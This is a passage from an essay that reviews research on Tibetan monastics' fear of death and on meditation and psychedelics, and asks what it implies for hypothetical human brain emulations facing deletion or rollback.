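Nichols and colleagues also asked people to choose between extending their own lives and extending somebody else's. Participants imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine would give them six more months. If they turned it down, it would go to a stranger who had the same disease and was very much like them, but whom they would never meet. They made this choice ten times, as the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years.

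Of the 240 monastics, 72.1% kept the medicine every time, refusing to give up six months of life even when the stranger would have gained ten times as much. Only about a quarter to a third of the Hindus and Americans did the same.

The monastics' choice is especially odd because the extra six months would not begin for another six months, and by their own account they would hardly be connected to the person who lived through those months. If they had acted on that belief, they would have been choosing between two strangers and should have picked the one who gained more.

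An emulation could face a similar choice if an operator had only enough hardware to run either a task copy for another six months or somebody else for five years. A copy who answered like most of the monastics would take the six months for herself. She might be more willing to give them up if the other person were a branch of herself, but the monastics' answers suggest that learning to deny the self wouldn't be enough to make her do so.

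The team considered kinder interpretations. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else about what they would do, or they may have believed that a monk does more good than a randomly chosen stranger. No lay Tibetans or Bhutanese answered this question, so we can't tell whether the monastics' training explains their answers. The cause might instead be something that Tibetans in India share, such as living in exile.

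### Could the monks have misread the scale?

One possible explanation is that monks misread the scale. On the questions about a core self, 1 meant strong disagreement and 7 meant strong agreement. On the fear statements, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", and the researchers later reversed the scores so that high numbers meant more fear. A monk who assumed that high numbers always meant agreement would have circled low numbers to show that he wasn't afraid, and the reversal would have given him a high fear score.

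If all the monastics had made this mistake, the fear they meant to report would have averaged 2.26 (author's arithmetic), almost exactly the 2.23 that the scholars gave as the ideal answer. This may be a coincidence, but the monastics' answers about the core self were also very close to the scholars' ideal. The same mistake would have reversed their answers to the other fear statements, though this would be hard to notice if those answers were near the middle of the scale.

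Real fear is a more likely explanation than a misreading of the scale. The lay Tibetans answered in the same language and had an ordinary average, so the mistake would have to be common inside the monasteries and rare outside them. The scholars, who were monastics themselves, seem to have read the scale correctly, and the choice about the medicine didn't use the scale. Nichols and colleagues do not discuss a misreading among their limitations, but they argue that the result is unlikely to be a fluke, because they sampled two separate monasteries and the reported fear matched the choices about the medicine. Still, the survey would be easy to repeat with the scale reversed, and this would be worth doing before anyone relied on the exact size of the difference.

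The translation could also have blurred two senses of "self". Tibetan Buddhists distinguish an ultimate self, which they deny, from the conventional person, who has a name and a history. A trained monk might have taken "self" in the first sense when he denied having a core self, and in the second when he imagined dying. He would then have been consistent in denying a core self and still fearing death, because the conventional person is the one who dies.

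### Why the fear might outlast the belief

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believe the doctrine of no-self in one way but not in another. Like Tierney and colleagues, they point to episodic memory and the ability to picture the future, which sustain the sense of being one lasting person. They quote *The Life of Milarepa*, a Tibetan autobiography in which the author recalls finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags, overcome with grief. The passage doesn't read like a detached report about a collection of passing mental states, although a Buddhist can reply that the author is using "I" only in the conventional sense.

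This fits a distinction made by the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa. Garfield and colleagues explain that he distinguished between the belief in a self that people get from bad philosophy and a deeper grasping that they are born with. Good philosophy can remove the belief, but only years of meditation can remove the grasping. Garfield and colleagues conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none" for anyone who wants to fear death less.

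Episodic memory could explain why the doctrine didn't calm the monastics, but not why they were more afraid than Hindus and Americans, who have episodic memory too. To explain the greater fear, Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still feel like lasting persons within this life but have stopped believing that such a person continues into the next. Death would then end the only self they feel they have, whereas Christians and Hindus expect their souls to survive.

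This explanation has two difficulties. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. They may coherently think that somebody will be reborn without thinking that it will be them, but the survey had no question about this. If so, their position is a little like that of the Friday person, who knows that somebody will wake after the rollback but doubts that it will be her.

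The nonreligious Americans are harder to explain. Many of them presumably expect nothing after death, and as a group they believed strongly in a lasting self during life. By the same reasoning they should have been as frightened as the monastics, but they averaged only 3.33. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the monastics think about annihilation more often and more vividly than people who have never studied it.

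Whichever explanation is right, an emulation would have inherited the features that seem to sustain the fear of death. If she read Parfit and agreed with him, she would still be more like a monastic than like Parfit in this respect.

The result is also a warning against selecting workers in the way Shulman imagined. An operator looking for willing task copies might ask candidates whether they believed in a lasting self and whether its absence comforted them. The monastics would do better on such a test than anyone. On these figures, the operator would therefore select the people who most feared annihilation and were least willing to give up time for somebody else.

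### What changing the belief does alter

Beliefs about the self do affect some decisions. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) reports four experiments on whether people give more to others when they expect to change. In the first, 125 adults had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children. Half the participants would get any winnings in a week, and the rest in a year. People who felt less connected to their future selves gave somewhat more when the money would come in a year, but connectedness made no difference when it would come in a week.

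People who expect to change might be generous for some unrelated reason, so in the second experiment the researchers tried to alter the belief itself. They gave 155 adults a passage about research suggesting either that people's characteristics stay stable or that they change. They also asked participants how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Some were asked about two reasons, which is easy, and others about ten, which is hard enough to make a person doubt that her identity is stable. Participants led to expect change gave away more of next year's money, but not more of next week's.

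A third experiment, with 140 people, used only the passage and got the same result. It also measured how much participants cared about their future selves by having them choose 32 times between a sum of money tomorrow and an equal or larger sum in a year. Those who had read that people change took the later sum about 18 times, compared with about 22 times for those who had read that people stay the same. This matched what Bartels and Urminsky had found. The less patient participants were, the more of next year's money they gave away.

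In the last experiment, 68 people listed the ten people closest to them and divided $155 between one of these people now and themselves in the future. They gave more when they felt closer to that person than to their future self. In those cases, the other person received $10 to $20 more than the future self, according to Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous?*.

These results agree with part of what Parfit said about himself, that he cared less about his own future and more about other people. It would be rash to extend them to deletion, because the participants were giving away a few dollars they might never win, and the effect appeared only when the money was a year away. If the belief doesn't change what someone does with $6 due in a week, it probably won't do much for the Friday person with an hour left before 17:00.

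The participants had also learned only that personalities change, which is a much weaker claim than that there is no self. The experiments measured generosity rather than fear, and similar texts had no detectable effect on fear in Tierney and colleagues' root-canal experiment. The monastics held a far stronger version of the belief and were less generous than other people, so the effect on small donations may not hold when a person's own life is at stake.

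### Practice instead of belief

None of the monastics was a long-term meditator, although Jarrett says they all meditated every day. Tsongkhapa would therefore not have expected them to lose their fear of death. Researchers have since studied people with much more meditation practice.

Experienced meditators can apparently weaken the feeling of being a self on request. In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 46 long-term meditators to do this and then interviewed them in detail about the experience. The state came with weaker beta rhythms in a region towards the back of the brain. A monk who passes an examination on the doctrine of no-self may never have had such an experience.

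Members of the same group in Haifa also looked at how meditators' brains react to death. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) describes their method, which relies on the brain's response to surprise. A participant lies in a scanner that measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. A word connected either with death or with something merely unpleasant appears on the screen. Under it, the participant sees the same face several times, either her own or a stranger's, and then a face that blends the two. About a quarter of a second after the change, the brain normally produces an extra response.

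In a sample of the general population, this response appeared with unpleasant words, and with death words when the face was a stranger's. It was missing only when people saw their own faces under a death word. The researchers call this pattern death denial, and think the brain treats death as something that happens to other people.

In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025), the group reported that 38 experienced meditators did not show the pattern. Their brains responded to the change even when their own faces appeared with death words, which the researchers interpret as acceptance. According to *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death denial*, a report on the project, the meditators also entered states in which their sense of self dissolved while they were in the laboratory. Those who showed more acceptance tended to describe these states as pleasant.

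If that interpretation is right, long practice can change a reaction that a person has no time to think about, whereas the monastics had changed only what they said about the self. But the meditators were not randomly assigned to years of practice, and those who kept it up may have been unusually calm about death before they began. It is also unclear how the missing response relates to fear. In a later sample of 50 people, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues found no link between the size of the effect and how afraid of death people said they were. A person's own report is probably a better predictor of whether their emulation will dread being deleted or rolled back than a quarter-second brain signal.

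There is better evidence that short training can lower the fear people report. Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*, ran a randomized trial of brief mindfulness exercises, and *Embracing change* cites it as showing that such training reduces fear of death and dying. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, earlier attitudes can't easily explain the result. Still, a person filling in a questionnaire after a calming exercise is under much less pressure than an uploaded person who knows when she will be deleted.

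### Psychedelics and the fear of death

Some people lose their sense of self suddenly by taking a drug. The 50 people in the later sample were long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink from the Amazon. They had taken it at 58 ceremonies on average, and nearly all had felt their sense of self dissolve at least once. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues expected the users' brains to respond as the meditators' had.

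The ayahuasca users said they were less afraid of death than the general sample, and slightly less than the meditators. But their brains showed the same pattern of denial as the general sample. Losing the sense of self for a few hours was evidently not enough to change it. The researchers hypothesize that meditators differ because they have trained their attention for years. The comparison is limited because the researchers tested the groups at different times, and because people who had bad experiences with ayahuasca may have stopped taking it before anyone could study them.

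Both the meditators and the ayahuasca users were fairly sure that consciousness continues after death. On a scale from −100% (certain that it ends) to 100% (certain that it continues), the typical meditator scored 80% and the typical user 90%. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues mention this to show that afterlife beliefs can't explain why the two groups' brains responded differently. But the low fear that both groups reported may come partly from expecting to survive. An emulation who thought deletion would end her consciousness wouldn't have this comfort, even if she had often felt her self dissolve.

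Trials of psychedelics in patients have had mixed results. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues count a 2016 trial by Roland Griffiths and colleagues, which gave psilocybin to people with life-threatening cancer, among the evidence that psychedelics help people accept death. A similar trial that year by Stephen Ross and colleagues reduced patients' depression and anxiety, but Dor-Ziderman and colleagues read it as showing no effect on death anxiety. Most other studies are online surveys, some with a single question about whether a drug changed the person's view of death. The philosopher Chris Letheby has remarked that headlines make psychedelics sound like a reliable cure for the fear of death.

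Even a clear success with these patients would apply only partly to an emulation facing deletion. Nobody chose to give the patients cancer, and often nobody can stop it, so accepting death may be the best thing left for them to do. The emulation is being deleted because an operator chose to delete her, and he could still change his mind. She might lose her terror and, thinking more clearly, argue with him.

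If long practice does reduce the fear of death, an emulation could complete it much faster than a monk. At the thousandfold speed Hanson expects, she could meditate for 10,000 hours in ten hours of ordinary time (author's arithmetic). But a rollback to a save from before she began would erase the practice and any calm she had gained. A task copy with a day's auditing to do would have no time to start, so the accountant would have to practise before she made the copy. An employer who thought a signed statement of belief was enough would have little reason to pay for that practice.
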